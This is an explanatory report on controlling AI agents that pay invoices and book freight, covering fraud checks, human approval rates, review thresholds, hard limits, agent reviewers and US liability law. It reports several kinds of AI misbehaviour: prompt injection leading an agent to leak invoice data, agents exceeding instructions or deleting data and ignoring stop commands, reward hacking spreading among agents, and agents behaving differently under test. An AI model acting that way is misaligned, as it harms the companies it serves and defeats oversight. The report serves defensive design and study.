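Davis recommends keeping payee verification separate from the system that starts the payment. If a bank or verification service can compare the account holder's name with the supplier's, the result should go straight to the payment software so that the agent can't misreport it. Zscaler's tests suggest that a trusted reference helps a great deal. On a second website, which imitated a cryptocurrency service, no model accepted the fake when the model also had the real service's address. Without that address, GPT-5.4 and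 Claude Sonnet 4.5 each accepted the fake in one of the set-ups.

AFP's survey respondents trust the callback more than any other check. About 94% of organisations use it to verify transfer requests, and 63% rate it very effective, though this rating reflects opinion rather than measured results.

It is crucial where the phone number comes from. In one AFP case, staff called the number in the fraudulent email, and the criminal confirmed the new account. The company avoided a loss only because its system failed to update the details properly and a later wire transfer bounced. An agent could make the same mistake faster, so it shouldn't choose the number or decide whether the call is necessary. A change to a supplier's phone number also needs a callback, made to the old number.

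Callbacks cost little because suppliers rarely change banks. If 15 of the jam maker's 300 suppliers switch in a year and each call takes ten minutes, the calls cost about $100 at $40 an hour. Preventing one fraudulent payment of $8,400 would cover 84 years of calls.

A delay helps mainly if someone uses the time to check the new account. When the jam maker records a new account, its software could notify the supplier through the old email address and phone number, then hold the first payment for five working days. If a criminal controls the mailbox, the supplier may still get the message by phone. AFP recommends setting standard payment times and closely checking any request for an immediate or emergency payment. The first payment should also go by a method that the sender can cancel or reverse. Among organisations that faced fraud, the share reporting real-time payments in email scams rose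 from 3% to 6% in a year, though wire transfers remain more common, at 49%.

A dishonest supplier can get past all five defences. Suppose a real consulting firm bills the jam maker for ten days of advice it never gave. The invoice contains no hidden text, the bank account is correct, and the firm will confirm it by phone. Advice leaves no goods receipt to match, so the jam maker needs confirmation from the employee who was supposed to receive the advice.

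## Deciding which actions still need a person

Some fraud checks end with a person's decision, such as whether a consultant gave the advice it billed for. A company that lets an agent pay suppliers or book trucks must choose which other actions a person should approve beforehand. The choice depends on how often approvers notice problems, which is less often than most approval procedures assume.

### How often approvers catch mistakes

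Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests. Recent experiments on both mostly involve programmers or members of the public, not accounts payable staff, but the task of reading an agent's short request and approving or rejecting it is similar.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of the company's programming agent. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. During each session, a research firm replaced one ordinary permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

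A treasurer would probably catch more errors than the testers did. The testers had no code or money of their own at stake, and Anthropic was comparing them with an automated check that it wanted to make the default. But even a treasurer who caught three times as many errors would miss more than half of them.

What the approver sees also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice lines into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the approver has no reason to object.

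Hossain and colleagues gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw only a short description of the next action approved 55% of the bad requests. Those who also saw the exact details, the original instructions and a log of earlier steps approved 32.5%. Another group saw the same facts plus a plain statement of the consequence, such as that the file contained raw invoice lines, and approved 24.2%. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance.

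With the statement of consequences, volunteers took longer to decide (a median of 33 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for the short description) and wrongly rejected more of the good requests (14%, compared with 8%).

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), members of the public supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those overreaching actions.

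| Experiment | How common bad requests were | Share that people caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | Half | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence stated | Half | 75.8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

People who see a bad request every few minutes have good reason to stay alert. Wrong payments are rare, so Anthropic's experiment is the closest to a treasurer's work in this respect, and the higher rates are probably too optimistic.

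If approvers tire, showing them more actions can make a company less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to 20%. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When software sent the reviewer only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. No people took part, and the result follows from the fatigue Turan assumed, but that assumption is reasonable because Anthropic's testers got worse over a session.

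Trained bank staff make similar mistakes. In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280 (Fortune, 2025). The payments employee missed the error, and so did the official assigned to check the transaction. A third employee caught it 90 minutes after it was posted, by noticing a problem with the bank's balances. Looking at different evidence may have helped more than having a third person check.

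In August 2020 three people at Citibank approved a payment on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. They meant to send about $7.8 million in interest and keep $894 million of principal inside the bank. According to BTW Media, all three believed that selecting one field on the screen would hold back the principal, but the instructions required selecting three fields. The final warning didn't show the total or that principal would leave the bank. The money went to 315 lender accounts. Some lenders returned it, but Citigroup needed an appeals court ruling two years later to establish its right to the remaining $500 million or so, according to Insurance Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022).

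These cases show that adding approvers achieves little if they all rely on the same screen and the same assumption. The cases don't tell us how often checkers catch errors, because banks don't publicise the errors that are caught.

### Formality or safeguard

Sign-off may often be a formality. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, but this alone proves little, since most commands are safe and even a perfect reviewer would approve most of them. Reports of agents damaging files are better evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 such reports. In 80 of the 105, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a technical command but not its effect on the files.

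However, a low detection rate understates the value of sign-off against fraud by insiders. Suppose a dishonest clerk sends ten fake invoices to an approver who catches 13.6% of fakes. If the chances are independent, the approver has a 77% chance of catching at least one, which is enough to start an investigation. Knowing this may deter the clerk. The chances are probably not fully independent, because an approver who accepts the first fake invoice may recognise the supplier's name on the second and check it less carefully.

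Approvers also know things that aren't in the records. A plant manager may remember that the consultant never turned up, or that the jam maker is about to stop using a certain jar. People seem to use such knowledge more when they have a real decision to make. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, but the gap suggests that a treasurer may do more good by approving suppliers, limits and exceptions than by approving 171 payments one by one.

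A signature identifies someone who has to answer for the payment. A company can also make a person answerable for an agent's payments in general without asking them to approve each one, but that person may not monitor the payments closely enough.

### When a review is worth its cost

A simple calculation can show which payments are large enough to review. Suppose the agent has prepared a payment of amount *A*, and the chance that it is wrong is *p*. If the company can't recover a share *u* of a wrong payment, its average loss without a review is *p × A × u*. A reviewer who catches a share *d* of errors prevents that share of the loss. If the review costs *c*, it is worth doing when

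*p × A × u × d > c*

or, rearranged to give the smallest payment worth reviewing,

*A > c ÷ (p × u × d).*

Suppose one payment in 200 is wrong (*p* = 0.5%), the company loses 60% of each wrong payment, and the reviewer catches half of the errors. A four-minute review at $75 an hour costs $5. The threshold above which a review saves more than it costs, on average, is $5 ÷ (0.005 × 0.6 × 0.5), or about $3,300.

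The answer is very sensitive to the inputs. Apart from the two detection rates from Anthropic's experiment, the figures in this table are invented:

| Situation | *p* | *u* | *d* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.5% | 60% | 50% | $3,300 |
| Reviewer as good as Anthropic's testers | 0.5% | 60% | 13.6% | $12,300 |
| The same reviewer after 50 requests | 0.5% | 60% | 5% | $33,300 |
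| Matched invoice from a long-standing supplier | 0.1% | 50% | 50% | $20,000 |
| First payment to a new bank account | 2% | 90% | 50% | $560 |

The last two rows show why one limit for all payments is a poor rule. A $1,000 payment to a new account needs review more than a $15,000 payment to the jar supplier with a matched invoice.

A company with inattentive approvers should try to improve its reviews before cutting back on them, as a literal reading of the rows with weak reviewers would suggest. For example, it could give approvers fewer requests and state the consequence of each one. "Pays $8,400 to an account that changed on Tuesday" is much easier to judge than a supplier name and an invoice number.

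Most companies now have no estimate of *d*, but they can get one by copying Anthropic's method. The company adds a few fake errors to the batches that the treasurer reviews, uses software to block their payment, and counts how many the treasurer rejects. If the treasurer rejects 6 of 20, *d* is about 30% and the threshold in the starting example rises to about $5,600. Twenty cases give only a rough estimate.

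The formula also omits the cost of false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly holds 2% of good payments and each mistake costs $25 to sort out, a review costs about 50 cents more and the threshold rises to about $3,700.

The same calculation shows what to review in freight. In the earlier example, a broker's agent agreed to pay a carrier $150 too much once in 50 bookings. A reviewer who catches half of these errors saves an average of $1.50 per booking, less than the $5 a review costs. If one load in 1,000 is stolen and each is worth $60,000, a reviewer who prevents half of the thefts saves an average of $30 per booking. The broker's staff should therefore check unfamiliar carriers and let the software enforce a maximum price.

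### Where the threshold fails

The formula treats the amount of a payment as given, but a fraudster can choose it. The jam maker reviews payments above $3,300, so an employee who knows the limit, or an outsider who finds it with a few test invoices, could send 20 invoices for $3,200 each and collect $64,000 without a review. KPMG's *Your money, their agent* lists many small transfers just under a threshold among the warning signs in payments by agents.

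The formula also treats errors as separate events, but in the Revlon case one wrong setting affected all 315 accounts. Suppose the jam maker's agent prepares 171 payments of $800, each too small to justify a four-minute review. If there is a 0.5% chance that a single fault, such as paying last week's invoices again, affects the whole batch, then $136,800 is at risk from that fault. With the same *u* and *d* as before, reviewing the batch prevents an average loss of about $205, which justifies more than two and a half hours of the treasurer's time.

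A batch review should look for faults that payments have in common. Without reading all 171 lines, the treasurer could compare the total and the number of payments with previous weeks, and check how many bank accounts have changed and how many invoices resemble ones already paid.

An average loss also doesn't show whether a single mistake could ruin the company. If the jam maker has $400,000 in the bank, a wrong payment of $350,000 could close it down, which would be more than 100 times as bad as losing $3,500. Payments that large need a person's approval even if the formula gives a higher threshold.

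### Limits, samples and a stop control

The weaknesses of the single threshold suggest several limits that work together. KPMG recommends fixing what an agent can do, with whom, how fast and how much, and requiring human approval for high-risk actions. For the jam maker, the settings might be:

| Control | Possible setting | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per payment | A person approves anything above $3,300 | Large single errors |
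| Limit per payee | A person approves anything that takes a supplier 20% above its usual monthly total | Invoices split to stay under the first limit |
| Limit per day | Unreviewed payments stop at $50,000 | One error repeated across many suppliers |
| New payee or changed account | A person approves the first payment, whatever its size | Redirected payments and fake suppliers |
| Irreversible method | The agent can't send wires or instant payments alone | Losses that nobody can undo |
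| Random sample | A person reviews 5% of the remaining payments | Fraud designed to fit the other limits |
| Stop control | The agent loses access after three rejected payments in a row | Faults that are still spreading |

The daily limit should depend on how soon someone would notice a problem. If staff check the bank statement every morning, a $50,000 limit caps the loss from a runaway agent at about $50,000. If they check only on Fridays, the agent could lose $250,000 before anyone notices.

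A broker could use similar limits for bookings. A thief with a stolen carrier identity may try to collect several loads in one day, so the broker's software could allow a new carrier only one load until that load arrives.

Random sampling works because a fraudster can't avoid it by keeping invoices small. If the jam maker reviews 5% of small payments and a reviewer catches half of the fakes, each fake invoice has a 2.5% chance of being caught. Over 20 fake invoices, the chance of catching at least one is about 40%, or 64% with a 10% sample. The sample also gives a running estimate of the agent's error rate. At 479 payments a week, the earlier estimate for Coupa's customer, a 5% sample covers about 24 payments a week, or roughly 300 in three months.

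The software should choose the sample, and the agent shouldn't know which payments are in it. Otherwise the agent might prepare those payments more carefully, just as models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test.

Some actions need a ban instead of an approval step. Yan let one group set standing rules for four kinds of action, with the options "allow", "ask" and "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions referred to them for approval. This group blocked about 40% of unwanted actions, compared with 59.6% for people who approved everything one at a time. The groups weren't perfectly comparable, since Yan recruited some of the rule-setters later. But if the jam maker's agent never has a good reason to pay an account in another country, the rule should be "never", because a busy approver may approve the payment.

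Software has to trigger the stop control, because a person watching the agent may not react in time. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), an article from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, reports that the founder of the software company PocketOS was monitoring an agent when it deleted the company's database in nine seconds. Claude Code, for example, returns to manual approval after its automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. For payments, the stop should also cancel the agent's login and hold any batch the bank hasn't processed yet.

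The company can then raise the limits as evidence accumulates. By the earlier rule, 300 error-free payments support an error rate below 1%, and 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%. If *u*, *d* and *c* stay as in the starting example, the threshold would be about $1,700 after 300 payments and about $16,700 after 3,000. The company should raise the limit separately for each type of invoice and return to the lower limit when it changes the model. It should also keep the rules for new payees, because a clean record with honest suppliers is weak evidence about fraud.

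### Why an instruction is not a limit

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to "confirm before acting" on her email. It began deleting messages from her inbox without asking. It didn't stop when she told it to, according to Yan, and she had to shut down her computer.

Yue had tested the agent on a dummy inbox first. The real inbox was much bigger, and its size caused the agent to lose the original instruction, according to ICAEW. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent exceeds that amount, its software typically drops or summarises older text, which may include the instruction to ask first, and a test with too little data won't reveal this.

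A payables agent could fail in the same way. On Monday, the treasurer might tell it to ask before paying more than $3,300. By Thursday the agent has read 400 invoices and their accompanying emails, and the instruction may no longer be in its memory. A limit in the payment software would still work, because the software checks each amount and blocks any payment over the limit, even if the agent has no record of the instruction or the limit.

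The software also has to be able to block an action outright. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but $1.4 billion of shares were sold before the trader cancelled the rest, according to Britain's financial regulator, the FCA.

The order produced 711 alerts in a single pop-up window that showed only the first 18 lines. Of these, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader overrode without having to read them all. The Bank of England concluded in its notice on the case that traders could easily click through the pop-ups.

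An agent can click through a soft block, a warning that the user can override, faster than any trader can. The jam maker's limits should therefore be hard blocks that only a person with a different login can lift.

### Agents that review other agents

A second agent might handle routine approval better than people do. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check built on a model blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and its performance didn't decline over a session. The human testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

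The check did less well on mistakes by real agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewing model detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. A payment reviewer might likewise take "please sort out the jar invoices" as approval to pay them. The check also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, a rate that would hold up about two good payments a week out of 479.

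The reviewing model in Anthropic's design receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It also doesn't receive the documents the agent has read, which keeps instructions planted in them away from it. This part of the design would suit payments well. A payment reviewer does need some documents, but it could get the order, the receipt and the supplier's bank details directly from the company's records.

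A reviewer that runs on the same model as the agent is less independent than it looks. *SEAM* (2026), a test of agents that operate software through its screens, asked models to judge harmful steps and separately let them act in the same situations. GLM-5.3-Flash answered "stop" in 405 of 450 harmful cases, or 90%. When it was acting, it went ahead in 202 of the 450, including 164 in which it had answered "stop". A reviewer using the same model would still have prevented those 164 of the 202 harmful actions, or 81%. This is lower than 90% because the model was more likely to act in cases where it had not answered "stop".

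#### Responsibility in teams of agents

Dividing work among several agents can also mean that none of them checks the result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams in which one agent managed eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below $1,000 per patient, but doing both was impossible.

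To save money, teams of agents let more sepsis cases go undetected than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. With two other models it was about 35 points lower, and with the remaining two the gap was small. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often. When they noticed harm, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, and it statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in this task but much less in a second task, a news recommender.

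Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could fix any part of it.

A payables team could easily have the same problem. One agent reads the invoice, another matches it and a third builds the batch, and each does its own step correctly without checking whether the company owes the money. The jam maker could make one agent responsible for checking that. This agent should be able to put a payment on hold but not edit or release one. Copying the remedy exactly would be a mistake, because an agent that can change anything in the process has all the duties that a company should separate.

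#### Cheating that spreads

Agents that share a record of their work can also learn to cheat from it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one faulty test rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

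Catching a cheat was not enough to stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected attempts stayed in the shared record. Of the 172 agents that saw them, 59 learned a method that worked and went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents helped more. When one agent cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 others also cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

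Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all the tasks were programming problems. Models also differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted. Whether agents would copy accounting tricks in the same way is unknown. An obvious equivalent would be an agent clearing a short delivery by changing the receipt from 96 parts to 100. If the software accepts the match, other agents that read the log can see that this works.

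The jam maker can reduce this risk by keeping rejected workarounds out of the records its agents read and by starting a new session for each batch. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When new agents took over with only written notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% rate among agents that had started with an empty record.

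#### What separation of duties requires

Separation of duties assumes that a second person will notice or refuse what the first one gets wrong. Two agents with different names don't necessarily provide that check.

| What the agents share | What can go wrong | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Either agent can prepare and approve the same payment | Separate logins, and software that rejects an approval from the login that prepared the payment |
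| Data | Both accept the same forged invoice | Evidence that the first agent didn't supply, such as the dock's own count |
| Model | Both tend to miss the same cases | A different model, plus fixed rules for amounts and bank accounts |

Shared credentials are the worst of these, because they leave no separation. Shared data is the next worst, since even an excellent reviewer will approve a payment if all its evidence comes from a criminal. Using a different model helps least on its own, because an attack written for one developer's model often works on another's, as the tests of planted emails showed.

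If one engineer can rewrite the instructions of both the agent that prepares payments and the agent that approves them, that engineer can in effect prepare and approve the same payment. A different person should control each agent's instructions, and neither person should be able to release payments.

### Whether money should ever move without a person

Srivastava, who designed CFAgentBench, thinks a person should always approve every payment, even once the technology matures. In his words, "segregation of duties does not disappear because the second employee got smarter". He also argues that one unauthorised payment can cost far more than automation saves, so cautious finance chiefs won't adopt agents without this rule.

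The opposing view is that people should review only unusual cases, because constant approval requests make them less attentive. Anthropic takes this approach in programming, where its automated check now handles routine approvals by default. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, serious harm the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users often chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in automated approval, because it sells the product and longer uninterrupted runs make it more useful.

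The two positions are closer on payments than they seem. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes an agent designed to work with people, reserves human approval for actions that are irreversible, harmful or impactful, and tells the model to ask when unsure. A $50,000 wire is both irreversible and impactful. The two sides disagree about payments that are neither, such as a $200 batch transfer to the electricity company.

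Srivastava's rule is affordable for payments, since reviewing every payment at Coupa's customer would cost about $300 a week by the earlier estimate. The main objection is that the reviews may not work. Anthropic's experiment suggests that a treasurer who clicks through 479 payments will miss most of the errors. But the rule requires only that a person approve the release, and leaves open what that person should check.

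A company can therefore still have a person release every batch, but give that person less to check. The treasurer would see the total compared with previous weeks, every new or changed bank account, every payment above the limit and a random sample of the rest. That might be 30 items instead of 479. No payment would leave without sign-off, and the treasurer would focus on the payments most likely to be wrong. For a company that pays once or twice a week, this seems better than adopting either position in full, although none of these experiments tested it on payment staff.

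Companies that need to pay within seconds, and brokers that book trucks while a carrier waits on the phone, can't use a batch release. They have to rely on approved payees or carriers, hard limits, and checks afterwards. A broker can still have a person approve its first load with each carrier, because that is the one step that allows more time.

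## Assigning responsibility and keeping records

When an agent's mistake costs money, US law usually leaves the loss at first with the company that deployed the agent. The company may then try to recover it from the recipient, the bank, the agent's vendor or an insurer. American courts have decided very little about AI agents that pay or book on their own, so most of the rules come from statutes and cases about banks, simpler software and human brokers.

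| Mistake | Who usually bears the loss first | What could shift it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays the wrong account | The company that sent the payment | A bank that broke an agreed procedure or knew of the mismatch |
| The agent accepts a bad contract | The company whose agent accepted it | A counterparty that had reason to know of the mistake |
| The agent books an unsafe carrier | The carrier and its driver | A broker that chose carelessly or controlled the driver |

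### When an agent pays the wrong account

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted, governs business wires and the ACH transfers that a payer starts. It applies only to instructions to a bank to pay money, so it doesn't cover cards and probably doesn't cover stablecoins.

Under section 4A-202, customers must honour a payment order if they authorised it, or if the law of agency makes them responsible for whoever sent it. If the jam maker gives its agent a bank login and permission to release payments up to $10,000, a $6,000 payment to the wrong supplier is almost certainly an authorised order that the jam maker must honour.

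If the agent sends $30,000, the jam maker could argue that it never authorised the payment, but that argument may fail. Banks and business customers usually agree on a security procedure, such as a one-time code, to verify orders, and an agent that holds the login and the codes will pass it. The bank can then hold the customer to the order even if nobody authorised it, provided the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank proves that it followed the procedure in good faith.

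But the bank must also follow the customer's written restrictions on which orders it may accept. The jam maker could tell its bank in writing to refuse any payment above $10,000 without approval from a second login. If the bank then accepts the $30,000 order from the agent's login alone, it loses this protection. A company therefore has good reason to set a limit in its bank agreement as well as in its payment software.

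Under Section 4A-203, the customer can also recover an unauthorised payment by proving that the order didn't come from anyone it had entrusted with payments, or from anyone who got into its payment systems or obtained the codes from a source it controlled. The drafters had dishonest employees and hackers in mind. Courts have yet to decide whether a criminal who plants an instruction in an invoice, without logging in to anything, has got into the customer's systems. They will probably leave the loss with the customer, since the weakness was on its side.

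Article 4A gives the payer little protection from honest mistakes. Suppose the agent pays the $6,000 jar invoice twice. Under section 4A-205, the jam maker can refuse to cover the duplicate only if it had agreed with the bank on a procedure for detecting errors, followed its own part, and can show that the bank would have caught the duplicate by following its part too. Otherwise it owes the bank both payments and has to ask the supplier for the money back. Even if the bank is at fault, the jam maker has to report the error within a reasonable time, 90 days at most.

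Redirected payments often carry the right name but the wrong account number. If a criminal gets Harbor Glass's account number replaced with their own in the vendor master, the payment order will still name Harbor Glass but will carry the criminal's number. Under the current New York version of Section 4A-207 (New York State Senate, *Misdescription of Beneficiary*), the receiving bank has no duty to compare the name and number, and it may rely on the number unless it knows that the two identify different people.

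The jam maker can refuse to pay its own bank if it proves that the criminal had no right to the money, unless the bank proves that the jam maker knew banks might pay by number alone. A signed account agreement that warns of this is enough proof. With such an agreement, the jam maker bears the loss and can try to recover the money from the criminal.

Carelessness by the receiving bank doesn't change this, according to LexisNexis (2019), which describes the rule as a way to promote automation in wire transfers. In *Studco Building Systems v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union*, a company sent about $559,000 to a fraudster after receiving an email that falsely appeared to come from a supplier. The credit union's software produced mismatch warnings, but nobody read them. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that the unread warnings didn't give the credit union actual knowledge. If a bank has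 an AI agent read such warnings, a court will have to decide whether the bank then knows what they contain.

The European Union requires more of banks. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a customer authorises a euro transfer, and to report any mismatch. A bank that skips this check must refund a payment that goes to the wrong account as a result, while a customer who ignores the warning bears the loss. Business customers can opt out of the check for batches of payments, but a company whose agent builds the batches should keep it and have its software hold any payment with a mismatch.

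### When an agent accepts a bad contract

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999 is in force in every state except New York, which has its own law. UETA defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without review by an individual, which fits an unreviewed AI agent well. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody knew what they did or read the terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form one. A federal statute contains a similar rule.

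Suppose the jam maker's agent orders 50,000 lids for $5,000 instead of 5,000 for $500. The lack of human approval doesn't cancel the order. UETA's official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. Blaming the software is unlikely to help. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

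Section 10 of UETA provides two remedies for an error. If the jam maker and the supplier had agreed to confirm every order above $1,000, and the supplier skipped a confirmation that would have exposed the mistake, the jam maker can cancel. The second remedy protects people who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and get no chance to correct it, not a company whose own agent made the mistake. It could even work against a broker if a dispatcher types $1,500 instead of $1,900 and the broker's agent books the truck without asking for confirmation.

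For other errors, the ordinary law of mistake applies. A company can usually escape a contract if the other side had reason to know that the company was making a serious mistake. An order ten times the usual size might give the lid supplier reason to know. If a broker's agent agrees to pay $1,900 despite a secret limit of $1,750, the carrier has no reason to suspect a mistake, so the broker probably owes $1,900.

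This test is harder to apply when software acts for both sides. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades that two programs had made at about 250 times the market price. It looked at what the programmer knew, because the program could only do what its code specified. A language model differs because no programmer chose its response to a particular email. UETA's drafters foresaw that artificial intelligence might let electronic agents act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition. No American court appears to have settled whether a company must honour a deal that its agent was told not to make, or one that the agent made because an outsider planted an instruction.

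### *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport*

A broker that books a careless carrier may face claims from people who have no contract with it. Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck veered off course and hit his tractor-trailer, which he had stopped beside a road in Illinois. The truck's driver was working for a carrier, Caribe Transport II, and the broker C.H. Robinson had arranged the shipment.

Montgomery sued all three. He accused C.H. Robinson of negligent hiring, which means not taking reasonable care when choosing a contractor for work that could injure people. Caribe allegedly had a "conditional" safety rating, which the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) gives to carriers with deficient safety controls. Montgomery claimed that the agency had found problems with Caribe's driver qualifications, driver hours, maintenance and crash rate, and that C.H. Robinson knew or should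 have known that hiring Caribe was likely to cause a crash.

C.H. Robinson replied that the Federal Aviation Administration Authorization Act of 1994 barred the claim. Congress had passed the act to stop state regulation from holding back competition in trucking, and extended it to brokers a year later. The act forbids states to enforce laws "related to a price, route, or service" of a carrier or broker, but preserves their authority over safety "with respect to motor vehicles". A federal trial court and an appeals court agreed with C.H. Robinson, but other appeals courts had split on the question.

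On 14 May 2026, the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026). Justice Barrett reasoned that a state's authority over safety includes the duties of care that its courts enforce, which both sides accepted, and that "with respect to" ordinarily means "concerning". She concluded that the claim fits the exception because a duty to choose a carrier carefully concerns the trucks that will move the goods.

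C.H. Robinson argued that this reading would let the exception cancel the whole act. Barrett answered that the act would still bar state laws on prices, routes and services that have no connection to safety. The company had a better argument based on a neighbouring provision, which bars states from regulating brokers' transport within one state and has no safety exception. It argued that Congress was unlikely to have protected brokers more fully on local trips than on interstate ones. Barrett admitted that the reason for the difference wasn't obvious, but thought it better to accept the unexplained difference than to rewrite the statute.

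Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Alito, agreed but called it a close case. He accepted that lawsuits and insurance could cost brokers a great deal even when they win, but left that problem to Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Bad Match, Big Consequences* (2026). He also quoted Montgomery's lawyer, who said a broker won't have a problem "if it's asking the hard questions of the carrier".

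The Court sent the case back without finding C.H. Robinson negligent, so Montgomery still has to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused his injury. The Court didn't define reasonable care, and it assumed, without deciding, that the act would have barred the claim if the exception didn't apply. Because the Court's reasoning depends on the safety of trucks, the ruling gives less support to a shipper that sues a broker for handing its goods to a thief.

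Although the case did not concern AI, the Court's reasoning does not depend on who or what picked the carrier, so a broker that leaves the choice to an agent can expect the same claim.

### What the $604 million judgment rested on

Two months later, a jury in Dallas awarded $604 million in *Lipe v. Lupus Superior*, over a March 2021 crash in Mississippi. C.H. Robinson had hired Lupus Superior, a carrier, to move a load for Arizona Beverages. According to Barner, in *The $604 Million Freight Broker Liability Verdict*, the driver, Gorgonio Gonzalez, had gone 164 miles off his route and falsified his logbooks to hide it. He later told his dispatcher that he felt sick, but he kept driving and hit the scene of an earlier collision. Gonzalez and three other people died.

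In August the award was still a jury verdict, although some reports called it a judgment. C.H. Robinson described the 23 July decision to investors as an advisory verdict, and the judge had yet to confirm it in August, according to FreightWaves' *Shipper liability takes another Texas setback; CHRW plays offense*. The judge has since confirmed it, as C.H. Robinson (2026) acknowledged in a statement of 16 October. The company is appealing.

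The jury put 45% of the responsibility on Gonzalez, the driver; 32% on Lupus Superior; and 23% on C.H. Robinson, the broker. It also found that Gonzalez was C.H. Robinson's "borrowed employee", someone who works for one company but under another's control. An employer is generally liable for its workers' negligence, even if it did nothing wrong itself. The victims' lawyers therefore add Gonzalez's 45% to C.H. Robinson's 23%, for a total of 68%.

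The difference is enormous next to C.H. Robinson's insurance, which FreightCaviar puts at $155 million:

| What C.H. Robinson has to pay for | Share | Amount | Above its insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own fault | 23% | $139 million | Nothing |
| Its own fault and the driver's | 68% | $411 million | $256 million |
| The whole award | 100% | $604 million | $449 million |

The outcome in the last row is possible because Texas law can make a defendant with more than half of the responsibility liable for all the damages. C.H. Robinson told investors that it might have to pay the full $604 million.

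Sources disagree about the basis for the 23%. Fusable's *How a $604 million judgment is reshaping carrier safety benchmarking* attributes it to negligent selection of the carrier. Barner cites a law firm's summary in which the jury declined to find C.H. Robinson negligent in taking on a carrier's duties, and traces the exposure to the borrowed-employee finding. Both may be right, since negligently choosing a carrier is a different fault from negligently doing a carrier's job. Lockridge's *$604 Million Verdict Tests Broker Liability After Supreme Court Ruling* (2026) reported that the broker bore the largest share, which is true only if the driver's share counts as the broker's.

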